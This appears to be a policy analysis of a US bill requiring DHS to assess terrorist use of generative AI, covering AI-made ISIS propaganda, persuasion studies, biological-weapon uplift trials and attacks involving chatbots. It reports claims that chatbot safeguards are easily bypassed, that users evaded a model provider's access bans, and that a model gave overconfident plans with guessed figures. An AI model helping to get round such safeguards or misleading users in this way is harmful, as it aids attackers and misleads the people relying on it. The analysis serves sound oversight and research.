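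In November OpenAI asked a judge to dismiss lawsuits over the shooting and keep the chat records sealed. It argued that conversations with AI deserve the same constitutional protection as books and video games (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). Companies have legitimate reasons to resist broad demands for private conversations, and a court may accept some of OpenAI's arguments. But the privacy commissioner could order the company to produce documents. Scott's bill would not give DHS that power, so the department would have to rely on what companies chose to share about conversations that never reached the police.

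## Assessing propaganda and recruitment

Terrorist propaganda is easier to study than private chatbot conversations because the people who make it want others to see it. DHS could collect plenty of it without help from an AI company. But videos alone would not be enough to assess the bill's first listed purpose, spreading extremist messages and recruiting people to violence. DHS would also have to establish that terrorists make material with AI, that people see it, and that it moves some of them toward violence.

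To show that terrorists use AI to make propaganda, an analyst needs the file, some idea of who produced it, and a reason to think AI was involved, such as the maker's own admission. Measuring the audience requires view counts, preferably by country, since the bill concerns threats to the United States. The platforms hold most of that data. Linking propaganda to violence is much harder, because investigators would have to reconstruct what a suspect saw and when, then compare the suspect with people who saw the same material and committed no violence. The public evidence is good on production, patchy on audiences and very thin on links to violence.

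### What terrorists have made with AI

The best documented case is a series of news bulletins. In March 2024, days after ISIS attacked a concert hall near Moscow, its supporters circulated a 92-second video in which a presenter in a helmet and fatigues called the attack part of a normal war. The presenter was synthetic, according to The Washington Post's *These ISIS news anchors are AI fakes. Their propaganda is real* (2024). The newspaper got the videos and related chat messages from SITE Intelligence Group, a company that monitors extremists online, so its account and SITE's own report, *Extremist Movements are Thriving as AI Tech Proliferates* (2024), rest largely on the same collection. SITE noted in its report that the presenter read out a report from ISIS's Amaq news agency word for word. It counted six such videos by 17 May.

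The Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET, 2024) also found that the videos repackaged official ISIS material as television news. Researchers differ on who made them. SITE and the Post attributed them to supporters, while Wells (2025), in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, attributed AI bulletins from March and May 2024 to Islamic State Khorasan Province, ISIS's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan. DHS would probably have to analyze the videos either way, but a branch that adopts AI as policy is more worrying than a supporter who makes AI videos independently.

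Some ISIS supporters disliked the bulletins. Afghan Witness, a monitoring project, found users arguing that Islam forbids animated human figures, and that believers should not hear ISIS news in a voice built from recordings of non-Muslims. They urged the producer, who went by Hisad, to use his own voice and an animated flag instead. Hisad kept posting AI newscasts. Wells found that synthetic presenters did not become established, and that ISIS supporters still mostly made propaganda with older tools.

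Al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen revived its magazine *Inspire* as a video series in late 2023. Based on analysis of the audio, SITE thought the narrator's voice was probably synthetic. AI use was easier to identify in another case because an al-Qaeda sympathizer, who made images to mark an anniversary of the 11 September attacks, openly praised the AI software that produced them.

More recently, ISIS supporters have used AI to turn written texts into audio and to make new videos of dead ideologues, according to *Coordinating Through Chaos* (Ayad, 2026), written for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism. Ayad told 404 Media about a video that placed Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the former ISIS leader, in a meadow full of flowers (*The Islamic State Is Using AI to Resurrect Dead Leaders*, 2026).

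AI translation gets less attention than AI depictions of dead people talking, but it may be more useful to terrorist groups. According to a later GNET article, ISIS supporters discussed using AI to translate propaganda in May 2025, after a user shared an Arabic video in a pro-ISIS chat room. The tool was Whisper, a speech-recognition model from OpenAI that anyone can download, so OpenAI may have no record of such use.

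On the far right, a neo-Nazi known as Flood made a deepfake of the actor Emma Watson reading *Mein Kampf*. SITE quoted a viewer who had been too nervous to look up the book and found this version accessible. Flood said he was "not really into fooling people" with his videos. The House committee's report focused mainly on AI content that people mistake for real, but Flood's video and the ISIS bulletins made old material more attractive without needing to deceive anyone. If DHS looked only for convincing fakes, it would miss much of what extremists have made.

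There is less evidence that chatbots recruit people. *AI Caliphate* (Criezis, 2024) cites a study by Miron Lakomy, who found that chatbots were of little use for finding terrorist content online. In November 2025, a user on a pro-ISIS website noted that intelligence agencies feared AI would help recruitment, and urged other supporters to adopt it and "make their nightmares into reality" (Fortune, 2025). The user was partly repeating Western officials' warnings, so the post is better evidence of enthusiasm than of a working method.

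Tech Against Terrorism, which helps online platforms deal with terrorist material, reported in November 2023 that it had archived more than 5,000 pieces of AI-made content from terrorist and extremist channels. It described this as early experimentation. DHS could use the figure as a rough indication of early volume but not as a baseline, because it is a total for one archive, not a yearly rate, and it predates most of today's video tools.

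### The AI "workshops"

The bill's backers say that ISIS and al-Qaeda have held AI "workshops" to train members. Rep. Pfluger made this claim in committee remarks published by his office, just after describing his subcommittee's findings on terrorist propaganda. He told the House in November 2025 that "we found" that both groups were "actively training" in AI, according to the Congressional Record. But none of the four witnesses at the subcommittee's hearing mentioned a workshop in their opening statements.

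The claim about al-Qaeda probably goes back to an announcement on 9 February 2024 by the Islamic Media Cooperation Council, a media group aligned with al-Qaeda. According to SITE, the group announced an "artificial intelligence workshop" on using AI in media work. The Washington Post reported the plan, and the German broadcaster DW repeated the Post's account. By the time the claim reached Congress, a workshop announced by a sympathetic media group seems to have become training that al-Qaeda itself had held.

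The group also helped publish a 50-page Arabic guide to chatbots that month. The guide was less sinister than it sounds. MEMRI's *Pro-Al-Qaeda Media Group Publishes Arabic Translation Of Online Guides To AI Chatbots* (2024) identified it as a translation of four English articles, as its first page stated. SITE traced some of the material to *Wired* and LinkedIn. The publisher had earlier translated guides to antivirus software and private internet connections.

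For ISIS, the nearest equivalents are courses for propagandists from its Khorasan branch and an April 2025 guide to AI tools and their risks, both described by GNET. These accounts support the sponsors' claim that terrorist sympathizers are trying to teach each other about AI, but none of them shows how many people attended a workshop or what they made afterwards. DHS could ask the intelligence agencies for this information, which would be more useful than repeating the claim.

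### How many people see it

For Ayad's study, the institute's researchers analyzed 500 accounts, channels and websites during one month from December 2025 to January 2026, including 350 accounts on Facebook and 50 each on TikTok and Instagram. On Facebook, they searched for keywords linked to ISIS and mapped the users who engaged with the results. One Bengali-language account drew 359,000 views in a month with eight clips from official ISIS videos. An Instagram account drew more than 709,000 views with 90 videos supporting ISIS and similar groups.

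*Forgetting the basics?* (2026), a study published by the online extremism research network VOX-Pol, identified 158 prolific pro-ISIS accounts on Facebook in January 2026. They had 375,788 followers combined, though people who follow several of the accounts may be counted more than once. Ayad's count for Facebook at about the same time was more than twice as high, but the two totals are not comparable because the researchers selected accounts differently and neither was trying to count every ISIS account.

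Both sets of figures cover all ISIS material, and neither shows how much of the audience watched AI-made material. Much of the popular material was old. Ayad found a TikTok account that had gained more than 283,000 views with clips from ISIS's early years. The figures also reveal little about Americans. On Facebook, Bengali-language accounts had the highest engagement with unaltered ISIS videos.

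Ayad found that individual ISIS influencers were getting more engagement than his institute had previously recorded. His report did not determine whether the cause was weaker moderation, the way platforms work or new tactics by supporters. In the interview, he gave more weight to cuts to the teams that remove such content. To find out whether AI also increases engagement, DHS could ask platforms to compare views for AI-made and ordinary posts from the same accounts.

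### The hearing of March 2025

The main expert testimony behind the bill comes from the House subcommittee's hearing on 4 March 2025. The transcript, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Digital Battlefield* (2025), shows less agreement about AI than later speeches in Congress suggest.

Daveed Gartenstein-Ross of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, gave the strongest warning. He argued that terrorists usually fail with a new technology at first, then experiment and eventually master it, as they did with social media, encryption and drones. He expected AI to produce highly personalized propaganda, deepfake recruitment videos and software agents that converse with potential recruits. He also said people could easily get around chatbots' safeguards, and that the Chinese model DeepSeek had fewer of them. He endorsed Pfluger's bill, but said it required assessments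 of encrypted, cloud-based communication platforms, which the bill doesn't mention.

Aaron Zelin of the Washington Institute for Near East Policy had seen little evidence that jihadists had used AI to deadly effect. Their supporters mainly used it to make graphics they would once have made in Photoshop. Zelin thought this still mattered, because making propaganda draws people deeper into an ideology and AI lets people without design skills take part. He mentioned early conversations among ISIS supporters about how to exploit DeepSeek, but said it was too soon to know where they would lead.

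Zelin also testified that his database of ISIS activity included 15 arrest cases since 2023 in which the suspect had watched or shared ISIS propaganda on TikTok. He offered no similar count for AI. DHS could compile a list of arrests in which AI-made propaganda played a part, which would be much closer to what Congress wants to know than a count of videos.

Daniel Flesch of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, spoke about Hamas, its supporters in the United States, and campus protests. He did not discuss AI in his spoken or written statement.

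The link between propaganda and violence is hard to establish, according to Kurt Braddock, who studies extremist communication at American University. Most people who adopt extremist beliefs never support or commit violence. Those who do are usually responding to events and relationships both online and offline, so an analyst can't easily attribute their behavior to one video. Braddock also suggested warning people about propaganda and giving them counterarguments in advance, a countermeasure DHS could consider for its recommendations. In experiments, this helps people resist propaganda. He expected it to be particularly useful against AI-made propaganda, which people may struggle to recognize.

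The hearing therefore supports the claim that terrorists' supporters use AI to make propaganda. It supports Pfluger's claim on the House floor that AI makes it "much easier" for groups to recruit and carry out attacks only as a forecast. In March 2026 Pfluger asked GAO to review the threat (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Subcommittee Chairman Pfluger Requests GAO Review of Threats Posed by AI-Enabled Terrorism*, 2026). This was a reasonable request because the hearing had settled so little.

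### What persuasion experiments can show

Researchers can't ethically assign people at random to a terrorist recruiter, so the best experiments on AI persuasion concern ordinary politics. *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) is a fairly close test. It showed about 8,200 American adults either real articles from foreign propaganda campaigns or articles on the same themes by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The propaganda's main claims won agreement from 24% of people who read no article, 47% of those who read the originals and 44% of those who read the AI versions. GPT-3 is now very old, but it could nearly match human propagandists with a fraction of the effort.

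AI seems to persuade people more through conversation than through a written message. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) reports on experiments in which almost 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 AI models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people 41% more than a written message from the same model, a difference of about three points. More than a third of the conversation's effect remained a month later. The most persuasive setup moved people by about 16 points on average.

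The same researchers found that tailoring arguments to the individual added little, which somewhat weakens the concern about personalized propaganda. Training a model specifically to persuade made it as much as 51% more persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, but that would matter little to a terrorist group.

These effects are large for a short conversation, but they are weak evidence about radicalization. Agreeing more strongly with a statement about public policy is very different from deciding to kill someone. The participants had also agreed to pay attention, whereas most people would scroll past an ISIS video or close it. An average over thousands of ordinary adults is also a poor guide to how the very few who might become violent would respond. The results could therefore overestimate or underestimate the risk. An isolated teenager who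 talks to a chatbot every night for months might be far easier to influence than someone who talks to it once for a survey.

Some evidence suggests that AI can shift more entrenched beliefs. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had about 2,200 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with a chatbot that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use AI against extremism, though believing a conspiracy theory is different from planning an attack.

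### Stronger recruitment or cheaper propaganda

SITE called AI a "gift" to extremists because one person can now do in hours what once took a team of writers, translators and video editors weeks or months. Thakkar and Speckhard similarly argued in *Caliphate AI* that the technology lets ISIS supporters spread propaganda more efficiently and at lower cost, and so reach more people. According to Gartenstein-Ross's account of how terrorists learn, clumsy early efforts are a poor guide to later ones.

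Wells accepted that AI could do these things, but writing in September 2025, he saw no significant surge in terrorist material online and little evidence that AI had helped groups target new audiences or made propaganda resonate more. Organized criminals had adopted AI faster, especially for fraud, even though they face many of the same practical obstacles. Terrorists may have been slower because their existing methods work well enough. For example, ISIS had volunteers translating its propaganda into dozens of languages, according to Zelin.

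Much of the disagreement depends on what currently limits recruitment. A shortage of propaganda is probably not the main limit, since ISIS clips from a decade ago still attract large audiences, so cheaper production may not bring groups many more recruits. Recruiters' time is scarcer. Gartenstein-Ross told the subcommittee that recruiters look for susceptible people online and build relationships with them, which takes patience and is hard to do in bulk. A chatbot that could do this with thousands of people at once would be a serious change, and the experiments on conversation make such a chatbot more plausible.

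None of the cases above shows a terrorist group using a chatbot in this way. For now, the evidence better fits Zelin's view that AI has mostly made existing propaganda work cheaper and opened it to less skilled supporters. That could soon change, since Wells expected terrorists to use AI more as the technology improved and the public grew used to it. DHS would do well to put more effort into finding chatbots that talk to recruits than into cataloguing more images.

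### Why a rising count can mislead

A rise in the number of AI-made posts from one yearly assessment to the next can be misleading. Wells warned that more AI in terrorism cases might only reflect more AI in everyday life. Better detection can also raise the count, even if terrorists post no more AI-made material than before.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Posts by ISIS supporters in the sample | 10,000 | 10,000 |
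| Share made with AI | 2% | 6% |
| Actual number made with AI | 200 | 600 |
| Share of AI-made posts that DHS detects | 50% | 90% |
| Number that DHS reports | 100 | 540 |

DHS would report more than five times as many AI-made posts, although ISIS supporters' total number of posts did not increase. Their actual use of AI tripled, and better detection accounts for the rest of the rise. If ordinary users' AI posts also tripled that year, ISIS supporters would only have kept up with everyone else. The table doesn't show whether more people saw the posts or joined ISIS.

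As AI video becomes harder to tell from real footage, DHS might also detect a smaller share of it and report a fall in terrorist use while actual use was rising.

DHS could avoid most of this by keeping its first-year sample and rechecking it with the second year's detection methods. In the example, the first-year figure would rise from 100 to 180, and the comparison with 540 would correctly show a threefold increase. DHS could also publish the total number of posts it examined and the AI share among comparable ordinary accounts. A share is easier to interpret than a large count with no total. For example, Wells cites an analysis of British far-right groups and personalities in which AI content appeared in about 2% of their posts on X between January and May 2025.

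## Assessing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

The second subject the bill requires DHS to assess is the use of generative AI to develop or deploy CBRN weapons. DHS could easily collect thousands of propaganda posts by ISIS supporters, but an accurate count of CBRN cases could be zero in all six assessments. Congress would still know little about the danger, because a single successful attack could do more harm than every other incident combined. DHS would need other evidence, and the best available comes from experiments that test how much AI helps people with dangerous work.

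### What a count of zero would prove

Even if DHS detected every incident and found none in five years, the average rate could still be above zero. If incidents occur independently at an average rate of r per year, the probability of seeing none in five years is e^(−5r). That probability falls to 5% when 5r is about 3, which makes r about 0.6, or one incident every 20 months. Five years without an incident would be even less likely at higher rates, so 0.6 is the 95% upper bound on the yearly rate. A sixth year without an incident would lower the bound only to 0.5, and DHS would need 30 such years in total to bring it down to 0.1.

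DHS would also miss some incidents. If it detected only half of them, five years with no detected incidents would be consistent with twice as many actual incidents, so the bound would double. In general, the bound is 0.6 divided by the share of incidents that DHS detects.

| Share of incidents DHS detects | Upper bound per year | Upper bound over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.6 | 3 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 6 |
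| 20% | 3 | 15 |
| 5% | 12 | 60 |

The lower rows are probably more realistic, since someone who runs a downloaded model at home may leave nothing for DHS to find. DHS couldn't tell which row applied, because it wouldn't know how many incidents it had missed. But it could publish the bound for several assumed detection rates, which would discourage readers from assuming that no incidents happened just because DHS found none.

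The count would also be slow to reveal a growing threat. If the true rate doubled from 0.1 to 0.2 incidents a year, the chance of five years without an incident would fall only from 61% to 37%, even with perfect detection. The calculation also assumes a constant rate, which is doubtful when AI models improve every few months, so five years without an incident would be poor evidence about the risk from a stronger model in the sixth.

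A count also doesn't reflect how bad an incident could be. If an attack that kills 100,000 people has a 1% chance of happening each year, the average is 1,000 deaths a year, yet there is a 94% chance that no such attack would happen in the six years the assessments cover. A count can also exaggerate the threat. Because attempts are included, DHS might report 30 incidents in which ISIS supporters asked a chatbot about a poison and got a refusal, and Congress might mistake what was mostly idle curiosity for a crisis. DHS could record how far each person got, from asking a question to obtaining materials to trying to make a weapon.

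### What the known cases involve

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a terrorist seeking help from an AI model with a CBRN weapon. The closest public evidence is in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which describes five cases in which people used Claude for biological research that could also support weapons development. Anthropic said it knew of no company that had previously published such evidence about its own platform.

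All five cases involved working scientists, and Anthropic did not assert that any of them intended harm. Several had links to state institutions or state research programs, and they or the services they used had evaded Anthropic's ban on access from their countries. One researcher spent weeks planning experiments on bird flu. Anthropic's safeguards kept that work on its weakest models, and the company judged that Claude had given only limited, mostly clerical help. Two other cases involved toxins, and that work went largely unhindered because Anthropic had designed its filter to stop novices from making known weapons, not experts from studying new compounds.

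None of these cases would count under Scott's bill without evidence of terrorism, but they show why detection is difficult. The same experiment can lead to a vaccine or a weapon, and a careful person with bad intentions would describe only the vaccine. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told The New York Times that users do not announce a plan to build a weapon and kill everybody. Those who reveal such a plan are probably among the less capable, so a count based on explicit requests could miss the most dangerous people.

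Looking for subtler signs produces more false alarms. Suppose 100,000 people use a chatbot for advanced biology in a year, and one of them is a terrorist. A filter that catches 90% of terrorists and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would probably flag the terrorist, along with about 1,000 innocent people. Investigators would have to look into all of them, and DHS would need a rule for deciding when a suspicion counts as an incident.

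### Trials with novices

Without waiting for an attack, researchers can study the danger by measuring uplift, the extra ability a person gains from an AI model beyond what other sources provide. They give one group an AI model and the internet, give a similar group only the internet, and compare the results. Without the second group, they might credit the model with help that a search engine would also have provided.

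Anthropic ran a small trial of this kind in 2025 for its model Claude Opus 4. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the other could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025), this trial and other tests could not rule out that Opus 4 gave enough uplift to require the company's stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, and Anthropic released the model with them. As of July 2025, the institute listed no such trials by Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu.

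Making a weapon takes much more than a written plan, so a trial in a real laboratory is more informative. Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, ran the largest public trial, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI, while the other 77 people could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off.

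From June to August 2025, the participants worked without instruction on five tasks that modeled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease. Only nine people completed all three tasks that formed the core of the process. Four of them had AI (5.2% of their group) and five did not (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have lowered the chance of success or more than doubled it. People with AI also tended to get further through each task, even when they didn't finish it.

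The trial does not rule out that AI helped. Before it began, the researchers assumed that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. So few people in either group did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one.

A larger trial could detect a difference more reliably, but it would be expensive. If 6% of people succeed without AI, researchers would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 12%, by the standard formula for comparing two percentages. Paying 700 people $20 an hour for 156 hours of sessions, the amount each participant had in the Active Site trial, would cost about $2.2 million before laboratory costs. That is more than four times CBO's estimate for the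 whole House bill, so DHS would probably have to rely on trials that others paid for.

AI models' results on written tests are more alarming than those from the laboratory trial. The Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods and how to fix failed experiments, and excludes explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a recent AI model, reports that the full test has 279 questions, most of which require images. Human experts scored 21.1% on the text-only questions. Leading models already outperformed experts on tests of this kind by the time of the Active Site trial, and Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for high scores on this one. Yet novices who used those models did little better in the laboratory than novices without them. A test score measures how well a model answers questions written by experts, but a novice may not know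 what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong.

### Newer models and expert users

The models in the Active Site trial are now old. Participants started with Claude Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and got GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Anthropic's own assessments suggest how far models have advanced since. It considered its 2025 models far from able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology. By June 2026, in the system card (the report on tests and risks that a company publishes with a new model) for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

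Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons risks. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain known chemical or biological weapons and use them to catastrophic effect. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. In its September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said it could not be sure the model had reached CB-1 but was treating it as if it had, as a precaution. It judged that the model had not reached CB-2.

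That judgment relied partly on outside experts, who worked through catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. A 0 meant it was no better than a textbook or a simple web search, and a 4 meant it was comparable to a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given an Anthropic model a 4. The ratings are a rough guide at best, because there were few raters and the chemists disagreed so much.

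Anthropic also tested whether AI could make up for missing expertise, using a harmless substitute for weapons work. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with someone skilled at using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops against an imaginary engineered disease. Two teams had specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best general team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants said they could not have done the task without the model. Because every team had the model, the exercise compared specialists with generalists and did not directly measure what AI added.

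Anthropic released the next version, Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of a similar exercise from the model's system card. Graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without the model, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how original its ideas were. Anthropic again decided that the model had not reached CB-2.

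Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agreed with the decision but criticized how Anthropic reached it. He wanted to know what result would have led to the opposite decision, and doubted that these tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before a release. DHS would face the same difficulty if it relied on companies' conclusions. A company can change its tests from one model to the next, and it has a commercial interest in the outcome. DHS could instead ask for the test results and apply a threshold it had set in advance.

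Company tests have also shifted towards experts, partly because Anthropic already assumes that several of its models can help novices. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the decision on Mythos 5.1, noted that the assessment therefore focused on whether models could replace or speed up expert researchers. That focus makes sense for a company that has already added safeguards against novices. But terrorists are more likely to be novices than world-class virologists, so DHS would still need to know how much models help novices.

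Most of these tests use versions without safeguards, so they measure what a model can do rather than what an ordinary customer can get from it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the public gets Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organizations must apply for access to Mythos, the same underlying model with looser restrictions. A good assessment would report both the model's abilities and its safeguards, because someone who got around the safeguards, or downloaded an equally capable model without any, could use the full abilities.

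### Information, skill and materials

Whether AI makes a CBRN attack much more likely depends largely on what has stopped terrorists so far. If they have mainly lacked information, a chatbot that answers expert questions removes that obstacle, but it helps much less if they have lacked hands-on skill or access to materials.

The historical record gives some support to the second view. Peter Bergen (2026), in *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, found that terrorists after the 11 September 2001 attacks experimented only with crude weapons of low lethality, although the Bush administration feared far worse. An earlier case suggests that even money and training may not be enough. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with trained chemists, released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed more than a dozen people, far fewer than an effective attack on crowded trains could have.

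Bergen nevertheless expects the future to be different. He argues that terrorists are often well educated, and that AI and synthetic biology will likely let them create pathogens in ways their predecessors could not. He also finds it significant that the warnings now come from AI industry leaders rather than politicians. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because although those leaders know what their models can do, few are weapons experts, and a reputation for building powerful technology can help their companies.

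The Active Site trial is relevant to this argument but doesn't settle it. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that people learn some laboratory skills best by watching someone else. But growing cells without a teacher, which the researchers had expected to be hard, was easier than they had assumed. Assembling DNA was much harder, partly because the models often gave wrong information. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes.

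Anthropic's testers also noticed that Mythos 5.1 presented optimistic plans and sometimes gave figures that turned out to be guesses. Users with enough expertise to challenge the model tended to catch these errors, while others built on them. So an AI model may help an expert much more than a novice, even when both receive the same answers. This supports the view that skill still matters, though experts' advantage would shrink if models became better at checking their own work.

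These tests provide little evidence about whether an attacker could obtain the necessary materials. Active Site gave its participants a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of supplies, and Hong and colleagues warn that the results do not show whether anyone could set up a laboratory or complete a whole project alone. A real attacker would have to buy equipment and supplies without attracting attention, and could not count on the safety training that participants received. AI might help with some of this, such as planning purchases, but the attacker would still have to complete them.

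The balance also differs among the four kinds of weapons the bill groups together. The main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is the nuclear material, which governments guard closely and no chatbot can supply. A radiological weapon, which spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, also requires controlled material, though some sources are in wide civilian use. Biological weapons worry AI researchers most because living agents can multiply and spread. Most of the published tests cover biology. DHS should therefore avoid giving a single rating for "CBRN", since good evidence about biology would be of very little use in assessing the other three.

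Repeating the Active Site trial with current models would help narrow the disagreement. If novices with AI now completed the core tasks far more often than those without it, that would be strong evidence that better information can overcome a lack of hands-on skill. If they still did no better, controls on materials and equipment would look more valuable than further limits on chatbot answers.

### The 2024 report on AI and CBRN risks

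DHS has written about this subject before. President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI called for a report on AI models that might pose CBRN risks to the United States, with recommendations on their use. The department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, which DHS has since moved to close, prepared the 24-page report, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, and finished it in late April 2024.

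The public at first saw only excerpts of the DHS report, as Barr (2024) reported in *Emerging AI technologies make it easier for bad actors*. DHS published the report itself in late June, about two months after delivering it to the White House. Its central warning was that wide access to advanced AI might give hostile actors an "enhanced ability to conceptualize and conduct CBRN attacks", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI's Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024). The department also said AI could help biosecurity as well as threaten it, according to Axios' *DHS: AI holds promises, risks for biosecurity* (2024).

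Two of the DHS report's more specific findings are still useful. DHS pointed to limitations in US biological and chemical security rules and their enforcement, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Releases Report on Impact of AI on CBRN Threats*. This matters because stricter controls on dangerous materials would work whether an attacker had learned from a chatbot or a textbook. DHS also found that AI developers were testing their own models in varied ways, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. These differences still make it hard to compare companies' results.

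The 2024 report is an encouraging precedent in some respects. DHS finished it in half the time that Scott's bill would allow for the first assessment, and released it without waiting for a terrorist to use AI in an attack. But under Biden's order DHS studied what AI might make possible, while Scott's bill would have it analyze incidents from the previous calendar year. An office that followed the bill narrowly could report that it had found no CBRN incidents and leave out the trials. Congress could prevent this by requiring a section on uplift that identifies the models and comparison groups.

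## Attack planning with ordinary weapons

DHS may never find a terrorist who used AI to make a nerve agent, but police have already found chatbot conversations while investigating bombings and shootings. The bill would let DHS analyze such cases, since its list of required report contents is a minimum, but would not require it to, because the weapons provision covers only CBRN weapons. US criminal law has a much broader term, "weapon of mass destruction", which includes ordinary bombs and grenades. If the drafters had used that term, DHS would have had to analyze terrorist bomb plots that involved a chatbot, though analyzing attacks with guns, knives and vehicles would still have been optional.

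### Attacks in which police found a chatbot

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army special forces soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas as explosives in the vehicle went off. The blast injured seven people. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, ammunition and the law on fireworks. The local sheriff said this was the first US case he knew of in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a device. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him information already public on the internet, along with warnings against illegal activity.

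A search engine would probably have served Livelsberger just as well, because he asked mostly factual questions and had years of military training. It is also doubtful that his attack was terrorism. He left notes with political complaints and described the explosion as a wake-up call, but the FBI concluded that it was essentially the suicide of a troubled veteran.

The bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, on 17 May 2025 is a clearer example of terrorism. Guy Bartkus, who believed that people should not be born without their consent, died when his car bomb exploded, injuring four others. The FBI called the attack terrorism. Federal investigators said that records from an AI chat application showed he had researched how to make powerful explosions.

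Prosecutors accused Daniel Park, who shared Bartkus's beliefs, of shipping him about 180 pounds of an ingredient for the bomb, and charged Park with material support for terrorism. Park died in custody before a trial. If the accusation was true, Park supplied something that no chatbot could. The chatbot may have saved Bartkus some time, but terrorists have used similar explosives for decades, and he could have found general information about them elsewhere.

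Scott's bill would not require DHS to analyze the Palm Springs bombing. Bartkus was an individual and the FBI considered him a terrorist, but he used AI to research an ordinary bomb. Both bombings also happened before 2026, the earliest year the assessments would cover.

The other American case is a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 that killed two people. The suspect allegedly discussed plans for a campus attack with ChatGPT beforehand, according to a news article on the House Homeland Security Committee's website. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, later expanded a state investigation of OpenAI. The comparison with a search engine is harder in this case, because a search engine can supply facts about a place or a gun but can't discuss a plan, object to it or encourage the person making it. Investigators would need to read both sides of the conversation to know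 which of these ChatGPT did.

Authorities have also said that a gunman in Canada used AI to plan a mass shooting, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). The Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT before the February 2026 killings are still not public, so outsiders can't judge what the chatbot contributed. Neither shooting would have to appear in an assessment, even if DHS found a terrorist motive, because planning a shooting is not one of the two listed purposes.

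A case from Yemen may be more relevant to the groups that worry the bill's sponsors. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that users there had tried and failed to build missiles with its model's help, ABC News reported. If the users belonged to the Houthis, the designated terrorist group that controls much of northern Yemen and has fired missiles at US warships, Congress would surely want to know about the case. But DHS could leave it out of its reports unless the missiles were meant to carry CBRN weapons.

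### How much a chatbot could help

The public evidence from the two bombings shows that the attackers consulted a chatbot, but not that they needed one. How much AI helps probably depends heavily on the type of attack. Driving a car into a crowd takes almost no technical knowledge, so a chatbot can add little. A nuclear weapon requires material that no chatbot can provide. AI could make the most difference in attacks between these extremes, where a person can get the materials but struggles to combine them or organize the work.

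Bombs often fall into this middle group. Faisal Shahzad had trained with the Pakistani Taliban, but the car bomb he left in Times Square in 2010 failed to explode. If AI helped people like him recognize their mistakes, more attacks could succeed, even if the information had been public for years. This is a reason to record failed and abandoned plots as well as completed attacks.

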